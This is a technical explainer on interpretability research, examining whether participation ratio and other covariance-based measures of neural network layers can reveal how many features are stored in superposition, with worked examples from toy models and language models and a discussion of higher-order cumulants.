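This case comes from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic test bed for sparse autoencoders, whose feature directions start out random. The typical overlap between two of them is 1/√768, or 0.036. An optional procedure pushes the directions further apart, but the paper notes that random directions are already nearly orthogonal in large hidden spaces. It measures superposition by taking each feature's largest overlap with any other feature and averaging over features. For random directions in this example, that average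 would be roughly 0.15, several times the typical overlap, because each feature's largest overlap is taken over 16,383 other features.

*Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines both benchmarks in a measure called "Welch-normalized overlap", which is 0 for a set of features with the minimum total overlap, 1 for a random set, and above 1 for a set that overlaps more than a random set. For equal-variance features that span the whole layer, 0 corresponds to a participation ratio of m and 1 to the value given by the random-direction formula. The paper also calculates the average number of features per direction in use by dividing the number of features by the effective rank of the matrix of their directions. In the *SynthSAEBench* example, that average would be about 21. This calculation requires a list of features because the effective rank doesn't show how many there are.

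### What sparsity contributes

None of the formulas above contains p, the probability that a feature is active, even though sparsity is usually why a network stores so many features.

The pentagon shows that packing in extra features does not reduce the total error when the decoder is linear. Suppose the features have mean zero, and the decoder reads each one by taking the inner product of h with its direction. Shi and colleagues show that the expected squared error, summed over all the features, is σ² times the total interference, or 7.5σ² here. Storing two features perfectly and ignoring the other three would give an error of only 3σ². Multiplying every reading by m/d = 0.4 lowers the five-feature error, but only to the same 3σ². No linear decoder can do better, because the best linear R² scores add up to at most m.

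A decoder that can apply a threshold is in a different position. Reading feature i along its own direction gives

f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ f_j,

and the second part is interference. In a tight frame the squared overlaps of any one feature with all the others add up to d/m − 1. Every feature therefore gets interference with the same variance, σ²(d/m − 1).

Suppose 16,384 on-off features share 768 dimensions, and each is active with probability p, so that σ² = p(1 − p). At p = 0.1, about 1,600 features are active at once and the interference has a standard deviation of 1.35. An active feature adds only 1 to its own reading, which is too little to distinguish it from the interference. At p = 0.001, about 16 features are active and the standard deviation falls to 0.14. A reading near 1 then stands out clearly, and a negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove most of the interference.

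Sparse features make dense packing worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues show this by splitting the training loss according to how many features are active. When features are very sparse, inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss. Minimising it then resembles the Thomson problem, which asks how mutually repelling electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere. The charges spread out, and features do much the same, so solutions to the Thomson problem reappear among the shapes in trained networks.

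Sparsity also affects how many features a network stores. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained toy models on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, the features split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with lengths close to zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width grew, more features received a direction, until all of them had one at a critical width. In their theory, this width is proportional to E ln(d/E), where d is the number of features and E is the average number active. With these numbers, the predicted critical width is about 265 times a constant.

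Guo and colleagues counted represented features by applying the participation ratio formula to the squared lengths of the w_i. This count can range from 1 to d because it measures how squared length is shared among the d features, and in their models it was always above m. The ordinary participation ratio of the activations would barely change at the transition. Their approximation assumes that the r represented features have equal lengths and the smallest possible average squared overlap, (r − m)/(m(r − 1)). These features therefore form a tight frame, so the covariance would have a participation ratio of m both above the critical width and below it, where the model may leave out most features.

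The direct effect of sparsity on the covariance is only a change of scale. If a feature's nonzero values have mean v and variance s², and it is active with probability p, its variance is

σ² = p(v² + s²) − p²v².

If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in Guo and colleagues' setup, its variance is 4p/3 − p². Making all the features ten times rarer while keeping W fixed divides every eigenvalue by roughly ten but doesn't change the participation ratio or effective rank.

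The solution of the purely linear network that Elhage and colleagues trained for comparison also did not depend on sparsity. With the best choice of bias, the network's expected error is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of W^T W − I, where I is the identity matrix, so sparsity only multiplies the loss by a constant. No such formula holds for the network with a ReLU, and its best W does depend on p.

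### Why the activations must be centred

Features in most toy models are never negative. A sparse feature that is 0 or 1 has an average of p, so the average activation vector is p times the sum of all the w_i. Covariance subtracts this average. Some researchers skip the subtraction and work with the average of hh^T, which equals

σ²WW^T + p²(Σ w_i)(Σ w_i)^T

for independent on-off features. The second term adds variance along a single direction, the direction of the mean, although nothing about the inputs varies along it.

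For the triangle, the pentagon and the opposite pair, the directions add up to zero, so the extra term vanishes. Random directions generally don't cancel completely, and the sum of d random unit vectors has a squared length of about d, which makes the extra term about p²d. When d is much larger than m, each ordinary eigenvalue is about σ²d/m. The extra term is therefore about mp/(1 − p) times as large as an ordinary eigenvalue, and this ratio grows with the layer width m.

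With 768 neurons and p = 0.01, the mean of uncentred activations adds about 8 times an ordinary eigenvalue, which lowers the participation ratio from nearly 768 to 713. At p = 0.1, it adds 85 times an ordinary eigenvalue, and the participation ratio falls to 89. The layer then appears to use about a tenth of its dimensions, although its variance is almost perfectly even across all of them.

The same problem occurs with real data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses participation ratio and effective rank, both computed on mean-centred embeddings, to study how varied language models' outputs are. It reports that without centring, the mean direction dominates the spectrum and both values are smaller.

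### How close do trained networks come?

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity, and estimated the number of features learned by summing the squared lengths of the w_i. The number of dimensions per feature tended to stick at 1 and then at 1/2. At 1/2, the features form opposite pairs with one dimension per pair, so the 30 dimensions hold 60 features. WW^T is the identity at 1 and twice the identity at 1/2. The participation ratio is therefore 30 in both cases, although the number of features has doubled.

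Ivanov and colleagues' 3,200 toy models give broader evidence, since networks that use nearly all their capacity should arrange their features in something close to separate tight frames. This arrangement doesn't fully determine the participation ratio, because different frames can have different eigenvalues. When the feature directions have unit length, each frame's eigenvalue is its number of features divided by its number of dimensions.

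A layer can use its full capacity and still have a fairly uneven spectrum. For example, a layer of 100 neurons could give 40 features a dimension each and pack 600 more into the other 60 dimensions. Then 40 of its eigenvalues would be 1 and 60 would be 10, for a participation ratio of about 68.

The shapes that Elhage and colleagues found for equally important, equally sparse features have similar eigenvalues. Opposite pairs have an eigenvalue of 2, triangles 3/2, and pentagons 5/2. A layer of width m with half its dimensions in pairs and half in triangles would have a participation ratio of 0.98m. An equal split between pairs and pentagons would give 0.99m.

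Ivanov and colleagues also tested the theory's prediction for individual features: each should lie entirely within one eigenspace, a set of directions that share an eigenvalue, and its capacity should equal its squared length divided by that eigenvalue. Across about 3.3 million features, the prediction worked best when features were less sparse. Very sparse features spread over several eigenspaces, presumably because interference was too rare to push them into regular geometric arrangements. The spectrum can still be nearly even in that case, since random directions also lack regular structure and still give a dimension close to m.

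The paper confirmed only in toy models that networks use nearly all their capacity. It includes the caveat that these results are especially clean because a toy model only has to reconstruct its input, so training acts on the weights only through the overlaps between features.

Guo and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion less directly. Their theory assumes the minimum average overlap and predicts the loss and the number of represented features fairly well in models with 10,000 features. This agreement can't show that the networks found exact tight frames, because random directions would have almost the same average overlap when features greatly outnumber neurons. The distinction hardly matters for participation ratio, which is nearly m in both cases.

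Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe similar results from other toy models. In some, the trained W resembles an equiangular tight frame. When some features are active more often than others, the resemblance holds only for the more frequent ones. One group used separate matrices for writing features and reading them back, and still found small overlaps that averaged zero.

They also prove that, besides minimising a squared error, such arrangements let a ReLU decoder identify, with high probability, exactly which features are active, provided the features are on-off, nearly form a tight frame and have small pairwise overlaps. This works for up to roughly m/ln d active features on average, again up to a constant factor. For worst-case rather than random combinations of features, their guarantee for equiangular tight frames drops to around √m active features.

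Evidence from language models comes from the output matrix, which converts the final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In four families of open models, the squared overlaps between the token directions in this matrix average close to 1/m, as they would for random directions. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, an average of exactly 1/m would give the unit-length token directions a participation ratio of about 3,790. This result depends on how close the average is to 1/m, because when d is much larger than m, the participation ratio is roughly 1 divided by the average squared overlap. An average of 2/m would cut it to about half the width.

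A geometric argument based on these overlaps predicts that a model's loss should fall in proportion to 1/m. Shi and colleagues report that fits to language models support the connection, but that its mechanism is not yet established. Token directions, which are visible in the weights, are also only a stand-in for features. The covariance of the activations depends on the model's actual features and on how often and how strongly each is active.

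## Does a low value mean there is little superposition?

A low value does not mean there is little superposition. In the smallest counterexample, Shi and colleagues store two features in opposite directions on a single neuron. If that neuron is in a layer of 768 whose other neurons never vary, the participation ratio is 1, the lowest possible value, yet a ReLU can still recover both features from that one dimension.

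A layer with 767 idle neurons is unusual. In ordinary layers, the variance is uneven because some features vary much more than others and because features tend to occur together. Neither requires the layer to hold fewer features.

### Features with unequal variances

The earlier calculation for random directions assumed that all features had the same variance. Now let feature i have variance σ_i², keeping the features independent and their directions random unit vectors. The trace of the covariance matrix is Σσ_i², and

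tr(C²) = Σ_ij σ_i² σ_j² ⟨w_i, w_j⟩².

The terms with i = j add up to Σσ_i⁴. In all the other terms the squared overlap averages 1/m, so together they come to about ((Σσ_i²)² − Σσ_i⁴)/m. Dividing by (Σσ_i²)² gives

1/PR ≈ 1/m + (1 − 1/m)/PR_f, where PR_f = (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴.

PR_f is the participation ratio of the feature variances. It reaches its maximum, d, when the variances are equal, in which case the earlier formula applies. PR is below both m and PR_f, so a few high-variance features are enough to keep PR low.

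Take one million features in 768 neurons, with variances that fall as 1/rank: the second feature has half the variance of the first, the third has a third, and so on. This is a fairly natural assumption for language. A sparse feature's variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active, and word frequencies fall off in about this way. The sum of 1/i over a million terms is 14.39 and the sum of 1/i² is 1.645, so

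PR_f = 14.39² / 1.645 ≈ 126, and PR ≈ 1 / (1/768 + 0.9987/126) ≈ 108.

The layer appears to use a seventh of its dimensions while holding about 1,300 features per neuron.

The features are recoverable if they are sparse enough. Suppose feature i is nonzero with probability 0.1/i, and is then +1 or −1 equally often. Its variance is 0.1/i, and an average of about 1.4 features are active per input. Reading any feature along its own direction then picks up interference with a variance of about 1.44/768, or a standard deviation of 0.04. Rounding the reading to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 is almost always right. This holds even for the rarest feature, which is active on one input in ten million, because interference large enough to make it look active when it isn't is even rarer.

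If the variances fall more steeply, as 1/rank², the participation ratio PR_f approaches (π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 2.5 as the number of features grows. A thousand features and a billion features would both give about 2.5.

### Features that occur together

Correlations have a similar effect. Suppose the features have equal variances and random directions, d is much larger than m, and every pair of features has the same correlation ρ. A share ρ of the total variance then lies along one direction, the sum of all the w_i, and the rest is spread almost evenly. Squaring and adding the shares gives

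1/PR ≈ ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/m.

With 768 neurons, a correlation of only 0.1 lowers the participation ratio from nearly 768 to 89.

Real correlations have more structure than this, and a network can adapt its directions to them. Prieto and colleagues studied this using text data with known features. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. Each feature is 1 if its word appears anywhere in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. They trained autoencoders on about 1.6 million such blocks. The encoder computes h = Wf, where f is the vector of features and h has between a few hundred and a thousand neurons. The decoder computes ReLU(W^T h + b).

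The reading of feature i, before the bias and the ReLU, is

‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ f_j.

When features are correlated, the other features carry information about f_i, so the second part, which is their interference, can help reconstruct f_i. The standard account treats this interference only as noise for the ReLU to remove.

Consider an idealised example in which twelve features represent the months. Let θ be the time of year as an angle, and let feature k, for k from 1 to 12, be cos(θ − 2πk/12), which is largest in month k. All twelve features depend on just two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, so their covariance matrix has rank 2. Suppose the layer represents the features with twelve directions spaced evenly around a circle in a plane, each with squared length 1/6. Each feature is then read out exactly, without a ReLU. One sixth of each readout comes from the month's own term and five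 sixths from interference. If θ is uniformly distributed, the layer's participation ratio is 2.

(The earlier limit on linear readouts, m/(1 − ε) features, applied to uncorrelated features. Here a linear decoder reads twelve from two dimensions.)

Something similar happened in trained autoencoders. The ReLU autoencoder arranged 12 synthetic features with cyclic correlations in a circle when it had fewer than 6 neurons, in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10, and in separate dimensions when it had 12. In the text autoencoder with 1,000 neurons, the months also formed a circle. A linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98, although no two were orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition.

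They also explain why training might favour the correlated arrangement. Using a ReLU to filter out interference requires directions of roughly unit length, so their squared lengths add up to about d. The best linear solution is a projection onto m directions, and its squared lengths add up to only m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore pushes towards the correlated arrangement. In the experiments, words clustered by meaning in narrow autoencoders, and in wider ones trained with weight decay.

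For the idealised circle, it is reasonable to say that twelve months computed from one angle are really two features, and that a participation ratio of 2 is correct. This view works less well for the text autoencoders, where the words are separate facts about a passage and only partly predict each other. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 on real passages, but close to zero when the input contained that word alone. Related words supplied positive evidence, while the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives in similar passages without the word. In an autoencoder with 800 neurons, the 522 most frequent words reached an R² of 0.5 linearly, and 4,073 others needed the nonlinear decoder to reach it. Both kinds of superposition can therefore occur with strongly correlated data, although these are single-layer models of word lists, and language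 models may use the two kinds in different proportions.

Low-dimensional structure can also appear with no superposition at all. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the compass direction of one US city from another. The network represented each city's coordinates along two directions, and it was still 93 percent accurate when only those two were kept, compared with 98 percent when intact. A plot of the cities looks as orderly as the circle of months, but its order comes from the two coordinates that the task requires.

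### Measured spectra of language models

The spectra of language models are often extremely uneven. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured six models on 20,000 token positions from WikiText-103, using mean-centred activations of the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. These are the results for the final layer:

| Model | Width | Participation ratio | Directions holding 90% of variance |
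|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 31 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 |

The middle layers of the three Qwen models had participation ratios between 1.02 and 1.09.

A layer with a participation ratio near 1 can still need most of its dimensions. Quemy tested this by compressing the activations to fewer dimensions and letting the model continue from there. Every model needed 70 to 90 percent of its width to keep perplexity, a measure of prediction error, within 5 percent of normal. GPT-2 small needed around 640 dimensions in a layer with a participation ratio of 1.4, though better compression methods might lower that figure somewhat. Nudging its activations along the eight highest-variance directions also changed its predictions about five times less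 than nudging them along random ones. These results don't prove superposition, since 640 dimensions could hold 640 orthogonal features, but they do show that the participation ratio reflects very little of what the layer was doing.

Massive activations are the main cause of low values. Early layers write very large values into a few neurons at a few token positions, often the first, and attention heads then attend to those positions largely regardless of content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect on variance in the middle layers of ten models over 5 million tokens. A single direction held from 70 percent of the variance (in Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9 percent (in Qwen-2.5-7B).

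The effect on participation ratio is easy to work out. If the leading direction holds a share s of the variance, and the remaining directions have a participation ratio of PR_rest among themselves, then

1/PR = s² + (1 − s)² / PR_rest.

So PR is at most 1/s², which is 2.04 for Gemma-2-9B and about 1.06 for GPT-2, whose s is 0.97. Raising PR_rest from 10 to 700 would change GPT-2's PR only in the fourth decimal place. The overall PR therefore can't show whether the other directions hold features in superposition.

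The choice of tokens can affect the participation ratio as much as the choice of model. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position of each text, the leading direction's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97 percent to 3 percent. This raised the upper limit that the direction's share places on the participation ratio from 1.06 to about 1,100. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same change left the share at 99.7 percent because that model's large values are not confined to the first position.

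This may explain why other studies describe much less concentrated spectra. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with very large middle-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, needed only one or two principal components to explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance in those layers, while models such as Llama-3-8B needed hundreds. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 2,048 tokens, the highest-variance neuron accounted for about 9 percent of the variance on average across its models, and the top five for about 19 percent.

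A single moderately dominant direction can make PR low even when the remaining variance is spread over thousands of others. Qwen2.5-7B's final-layer value of 19 is what one direction with 23 percent of the variance would produce if the other 3,583 shared the rest equally. In such a layer, the top 19 directions would hold less than a quarter of the variance, far below the 70 to 80 percent expected from the rule of thumb for the top PR directions.

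A low value is also not a fixed property of an architecture. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained nine models of the same size class as GPT-2 small, five of them successfully. Their participation ratio fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Quemy found 1.4 at the last layer of the released GPT-2 small, but measured after the final normalisation step, which may account for some of the gap. A training penalty that pushed every layer towards the output directions cut the average in the earlier layers from about 25 to 14, while perplexity and two language benchmarks stayed in the normal range. Inserting a fixed rotation partway through the network roughly doubled that average, also at normal quality. The number of features is unlikely to have changed by the same factors.

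Low values do sometimes indicate a problem. A companion study, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), reports early-layer participation ratios of 98 to 107 for five successful training runs and 30 to 46 for three failed ones. But those runs all used the same architecture and data, and prediction quality provided an independent check.

Effective rank has an extra difficulty because its two versions give very different values when one direction dominates. Suppose one of 3,584 directions holds 99.9 percent of the variance and the others share the rest equally. The effective rank is about 1.02 when computed from covariance eigenvalues and about 400 when computed from singular values.

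Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tracked effective rank through the layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models over 16 million tokens. It generally rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers and then levelled off. They interpret the early rise as the model storing candidate next tokens in superposition until its capacity saturates. The plateau can't establish that capacity has saturated, because effective rank levels off when new updates stop spreading the variance, and a layer can still gain features after that. The toy models doubled from 30 features to 60 while their participation ratio stayed constant.

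### Too few samples and too much noise

Researchers estimate the true covariance from a sample, and small samples make participation ratio too low. The ratio's denominator, tr(C²), is the average of (x · y)², where x and y are the activations from two independent inputs with the mean removed. The usual calculation averages over all pairs in the sample, including each input paired with itself. Those self-pairs contribute ‖x‖⁴, which is far larger, so they inflate the denominator.

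With a sample of 1,000 inputs from 768 independent Gaussian dimensions of variance 1, the estimate is about 434, when the true value is 768. The average (x · y)² is 768 for two different inputs and about 591,000 for an input paired with itself. Only one pair in a thousand is an input paired with itself, but these pairs raise the overall average to about 1,359. Dividing the numerator, which is about 768², by this average gives the estimate of 434.

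Chun and colleagues give a general approximation for the uncorrected estimate,

1/PR_naive ≈ 1/T + 1/Q + 1/PR,

where Q is the number of neurons sampled from a much larger population. Someone who observes a whole layer can drop the 1/Q term, and the remaining formula also gives 434. It has the same form as the random-directions formula because the samples themselves behave like random directions.

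Estimating a true value of 768 to within 5 percent would take about 14,600 inputs, but a true value of 10 would be estimated as 9.9 with only 1,000. The bias is therefore worst for high values and can't explain the values near 1 in GPT-2 and Qwen. The approximation assumes that all inputs produce activations of similar length. If a few tokens have enormous activations, the effective sample is much smaller than T.

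Dividing by the maximum possible value doesn't remove the bias. *Latent Performance Profiling* divides by the smaller of the sample size and the width. With 2,048 tokens and 4,096 neurons, an isotropic layer would have an estimated participation ratio of about 1,365 and score 0.67 instead of 1.

Noise has the opposite effect. Noise of equal variance in every neuron adds the same constant to every eigenvalue, which raises their mean without changing their spread. The participation ratio is m/(1 + s²/μ²), where s is now the standard deviation of all m eigenvalues and μ is their mean, so it rises unless the spectrum was already flat. For example, suppose 10 of 768 directions have variance 1 and the rest have none. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 per neuron raises the participation ratio from 10 to about 30, because the 758 tiny variances add up. This matters most for brain recordings, where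 responses to the same stimulus vary from one presentation to the next.

Chun and colleagues' estimator corrects for sampling bias by averaging only over distinct inputs, and over distinct neurons too when the neurons are a sample. Centring complicates the formula because it requires estimating the mean, so some terms involve four different inputs. The numerator and denominator are each unbiased, but their ratio has a small bias that is usually negligible. To correct for noise, the method needs two recordings of the same neurons and stimuli. It multiplies values from the first by values from the second so that independent noise averages out, but slow drifts that affect both recordings remain.

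They first tested it on synthetic data with a true dimensionality of 50 and added noise, where it recovered the right value across a wide range of sample sizes. They then took subsamples of four sets of brain recordings from mice, monkeys and humans. The true dimensionality of these recordings is unknown, but the corrected estimate changed least as the samples shrank.

The language-model test used the last-token activations of Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages, in layers of 4,096 neurons. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected estimate was inevitably far too low, because 48 inputs allow at most 47 nonzero eigenvalues. It still showed the general pattern, a rise towards the middle layers and then a fall. The corrected estimate also showed finer differences between layers.

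Participation ratio can't exceed the layer's width, however well it is estimated. The correction for sampled neurons can return a value above the number of neurons recorded because it estimates the dimensionality of the larger population they came from. That dimensionality can't exceed the population's size. When all the neurons in a layer are available, only the correction for inputs applies.

### Four codes for the same layer

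High and low participation ratios can each occur with or without superposition. All four codes below use 768 neurons and independent features, and the two codes in each row have nearly the same participation ratio.

| | With superposition | Without superposition |
|---|---|---|
| High: PR ≈ 734 | 16,384 on-off features in random directions, each active on one input in a thousand | 734 features of equal variance, each on its own neuron |
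| Low: PR ≈ 108 | One million features in random directions, with values −1, 0 and 1; feature i is active with probability 0.1/i | 108 features of equal variance, each on its own neuron |

The layer in the bottom row has the most features, about 60 times as many as the superposed layer above it, but its participation ratio is about a seventh as large.

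## Why can the covariance not tell many features from few, and what can?

Two layers with the same participation ratio can still have different covariance matrices. For example, of the two codes with a participation ratio near 734, the superposed one has variance in all 768 directions, while the orthogonal one has none in 34 of them. A better statistic of the covariance might therefore separate them, and it could also exceed m. But no statistic of the covariance, even one that can exceed m, can count features in general, because layers with very different numbers of features can have exactly the same covariance matrix.

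### Many sets of directions for one covariance matrix

Take uncorrelated features and rescale them to variance 1, so that a high-variance feature simply has a longer direction w_i. Then C = WW^T. If Q is an orthogonal d by d matrix, meaning that QQ^T = I, then

(WQ)(WQ)^T = W QQ^T W^T = WW^T = C.

The columns of WQ are mixtures of the old directions, and they produce the same covariance. Kofidis (2001), in *Blind Source Separation*, a tutorial on recovering signals from unknown mixtures, shows that second-order statistics determine W only up to an orthogonal factor. If the features are Gaussian, no other statistic helps either, because the mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution.

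The number of features can also change while the covariance stays the same. Scherlis and colleagues split one feature into two this way in their proof, by adding a column of zeros to W and rotating it with an existing column.

Do these extra features have to be odd in some way, for instance much weaker than the others? They don't. Rotating two columns a and b through an angle θ replaces them with cos θ · a + sin θ · b and −sin θ · a + cos θ · b, which preserves their contribution to WW^T. As θ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the squared length of the first column moves continuously from that of a to that of b, so it passes through every value in between. This is enough to make all the lengths equal. For example, here is how to get four equally long directions from the spectrum (4, 1, 1) on three neurons:

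1. Start with one column along each principal direction and one column of zeros. The squared lengths are 4, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 1.5.
2. Rotate the longest column with the zero column until one of them has squared length 1.5. The other has 2.5.
3. Rotate the 2.5 column with a column of squared length 1 until one of them has 1.5. The other has 2.
4. Rotate the 2 column with the remaining 1 column. Both can reach 1.5.

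Each rotation fixes one column, so d − 1 rotations are enough for any spectrum and any d that is at least the rank.

The general result is the Schur–Horn theorem, which determines which lengths the vectors in a frame (a set of vectors that spans a space) can have for a given spectrum. Casazza and Woodland (2014) give the condition in *The fundamentals of Spectral Tetris frame constructions*: the squared lengths must have the same sum as the eigenvalues, and for every k, the k largest squared lengths must sum to at most the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. Equal lengths with the right sum always satisfy this. *Constructing finite frames of a given spectrum and set of lengths* (2011) explains that the theorem applies because the Gram matrix W^T W has the squared lengths on its diagonal and the same nonzero eigenvalues as WW^T.

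W has d columns, so WW^T has rank at most d. A covariance of rank r therefore implies only that there are at least r features.

The covariance also doesn't show whether a decoder could read the features. Casazza and Woodland describe Spectral Tetris, a method that builds a set of directions by filling in W a column or two at a time. Their first example places 11 unit-length directions in four dimensions, with all four eigenvalues equal to 11/4. The first two directions are identical, so no decoder could tell those two features apart. Yet every other tight frame of 11 unit vectors in four dimensions has the same covariance, including those with no repeated directions.

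### Three layers with the same covariance

The pentagon gives a small case in which everything is easy to calculate. Consider three layers of two neurons:

- The first layer stores five independent on-off features in a pentagon. Each is active 5 percent of the time, so its variance is σ² = 0.0475.
- The second layer stores two independent features, one per neuron. Each is also active 5 percent of the time, but its active value is √2.5, or about 1.58, so its variance is 2.5σ².
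- The third layer has no features at all. Its activations are a Gaussian cloud with variance 2.5σ² in every direction.

All three covariance matrices equal 2.5σ² times the identity, so the participation ratio, the effective rank and any other count based on the eigenvalues are 2 in each case.

A scatter plot of the activations would distinguish the three layers. In the first layer, 77 percent of inputs activate no feature and land on a single point, and another 20 percent activate exactly one feature and land on the five corners of the pentagon. The second layer puts 90 percent of inputs on one point and nearly all the rest on two others. The third produces a smooth round cloud. A cloud like this, matched to a real layer's covariance, is a useful control for sparse autoencoders. The covariance misses the differences between the layers because it only averages products of two coordinates at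 a time.

### Can we work backwards from the spectrum anyway?

The best objection is that real features are not chosen to fool anyone. If we can assume that their directions are random and their variances equal, participation ratio does depend on d, and solving PR = dm/(d + m − 1) gives

d = PR(m − 1)/(m − PR).

This estimate can exceed m. It is also very sensitive to measurement error, as we saw, but suppose the participation ratio is known exactly. The larger problem is what happens when the assumptions are wrong. With 768 neurons:

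| Features in the layer | True number | Participation ratio | Estimate of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions, equal variances | 16,384 | 733.7 | about 16,400 |
| One neuron each, equal variances | 734 | 734 | about 16,600 |
| Tight frame, equal lengths and variances | any number from 768 up | 768 | infinite |
| Random directions, variances falling as 1/rank | 1,000,000 | 108 | 126 |

The formula reports more than 20 features per neuron for the second row, which has no superposition, and fewer features than neurons for the last row, which has about 1,300 features per neuron. The participation ratio doesn't show which row a layer belongs to. The full spectrum would help with the second row, where 34 eigenvalues are zero, but the Schur–Horn theorem guarantees that for any spectrum, some code with a different number of features has exactly the same spectrum.

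Total variance looks more promising, because it keeps growing as features are added. If each of d features contributes a variance of σ², the total is dσ², and dividing by σ² gives d. This works for any arrangement, including a tight frame. For the pentagon, it gives 5σ²/σ² = 5, the correct count.

Working out the number of features from the total variance requires knowing σ². The two-feature layer above also has total variance 5σ², because each of its features has variance 2.5σ², so the covariance cannot distinguish many weak features from a few strong ones.

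Activation scale is also partly arbitrary. Multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Since ReLU(10x) = 10 ReLU(x), the network computes exactly the same outputs, but that neuron's variance is 100 times as large. (This affects participation ratio too. Doing it to one of 768 uncorrelated neurons with equal variances lowers the participation ratio from 768 to about 70.)

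Someone might still find σ² from individual activations, for example by noticing that they cluster at regular steps, but the covariance does not show those steps.

### What the fourth cumulant adds

Cumulants are statistics of a distribution, and each cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of the variables' own cumulants. The second cumulant is the variance, and every cumulant above the second is zero for a Gaussian. For a variable x with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is the average of x⁴ minus three times the squared variance. Dividing it by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, which is large when a variable is usually near its average and occasionally far from it, as a sparse feature is. An on-off feature that is active 5 percent of the time has an excess kurtosis of about 15, and one active 0.1 percent of the time has about 995.

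Now look at the activations along some direction u. If the features are independent with variances σ_i² and fourth cumulants κ_i, then

variance of u · h = Σ σ_i² (u · w_i)²,

fourth cumulant of u · h = Σ κ_i (u · w_i)⁴.

*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) writes the fourth cumulant of the whole vector as a tensor, an array with four indices instead of a matrix's two. This tensor is a sum of d terms, one for each feature.

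The two formulas differ only in the power. Any sum of squares in m variables, however many terms it has, can be rewritten as a sum of at most m squares, and diagonalising a covariance matrix does this. Sums of fourth powers usually can't be reduced to at most m terms in the same way.

Take three features on two neurons, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let u = (x, y). If each feature has variance 1, the variance along u is

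x² + y² + (x + y)² = (3/2)(x + y)² + (1/2)(x − y)².

The right-hand side describes two features at right angles, so the same covariance can come from either two features or three. If each feature's fourth cumulant is also 1, the fourth cumulant along u is x⁴ + y⁴ + (x + y)⁴, which cannot be written as a sum of two fourth powers of linear expressions in x and y.

To check, arrange the fourth cumulant as a matrix whose rows and columns correspond to pairs of neurons instead of single neurons. A feature with direction (a, b) contributes the vector (a², ab, b²) multiplied by its own transpose, which is a matrix of rank 1. The three features have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and their contributions add up to

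| | First neuron squared | Product of both | Second neuron squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron squared | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron squared | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The matrix has determinant 1, so its rank is 3. If the features are independent, two of them could give a rank of at most 2, so the two neurons must carry at least three.

Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, call this rearrangement a flattening. Its rank can reach m(m + 1)/2, the number of different pairs among m neurons, including each neuron paired with itself. For 768 neurons that is 295,296.

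The tensor's rank, which is the smallest number of fourth-power terms that add up to it, can exceed the rank of its flattening. Wang and Seigal cite results showing that, for generic directions, the decomposition is unique as long as the number of terms is below roughly (m + 1)(m + 2)(m + 3)/24. (Generic directions avoid special coincidences, as random directions do with probability 1.) With 768 neurons, the limit is about 19 million features. However, this result assumes exact cumulants, and the tensor has 14.6 billion distinct entries to estimate.

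The fourth cumulant differs across the three layers with identical covariances. The excess kurtosis is about 4.5 in every direction for the pentagon and 0 in every direction for the Gaussian cloud. For the two orthogonal features, it falls from 15 along either neuron to 7.5 halfway between them. When the cumulant is flattened into a matrix, its rank is 3 for the pentagon, 0 for the Gaussian cloud and 2 for the orthogonal features. The pentagon's rank of 3 shows that the layer has more features than its two neurons, but it cannot show that there are five, because 3 is the maximum rank for two neurons.

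### Using more than one covariance matrix

The non-uniqueness argument applies to a single covariance matrix. Several covariance matrices from the same layer can contain more information, even though each only averages products of two coordinates.

Kofidis describes one version for signals that vary over time. It uses the ordinary covariance and the covariance between the activations at one moment and those a fixed number of steps later. For independent features, this second covariance is a sum of the same matrices w_i w_i^T with new weights, which reflect how long each feature tends to persist. If there are at most m features and no two persist equally at that delay, the two covariances determine all the directions. Kofidis warns that the method becomes unreliable when two features have similar time patterns.

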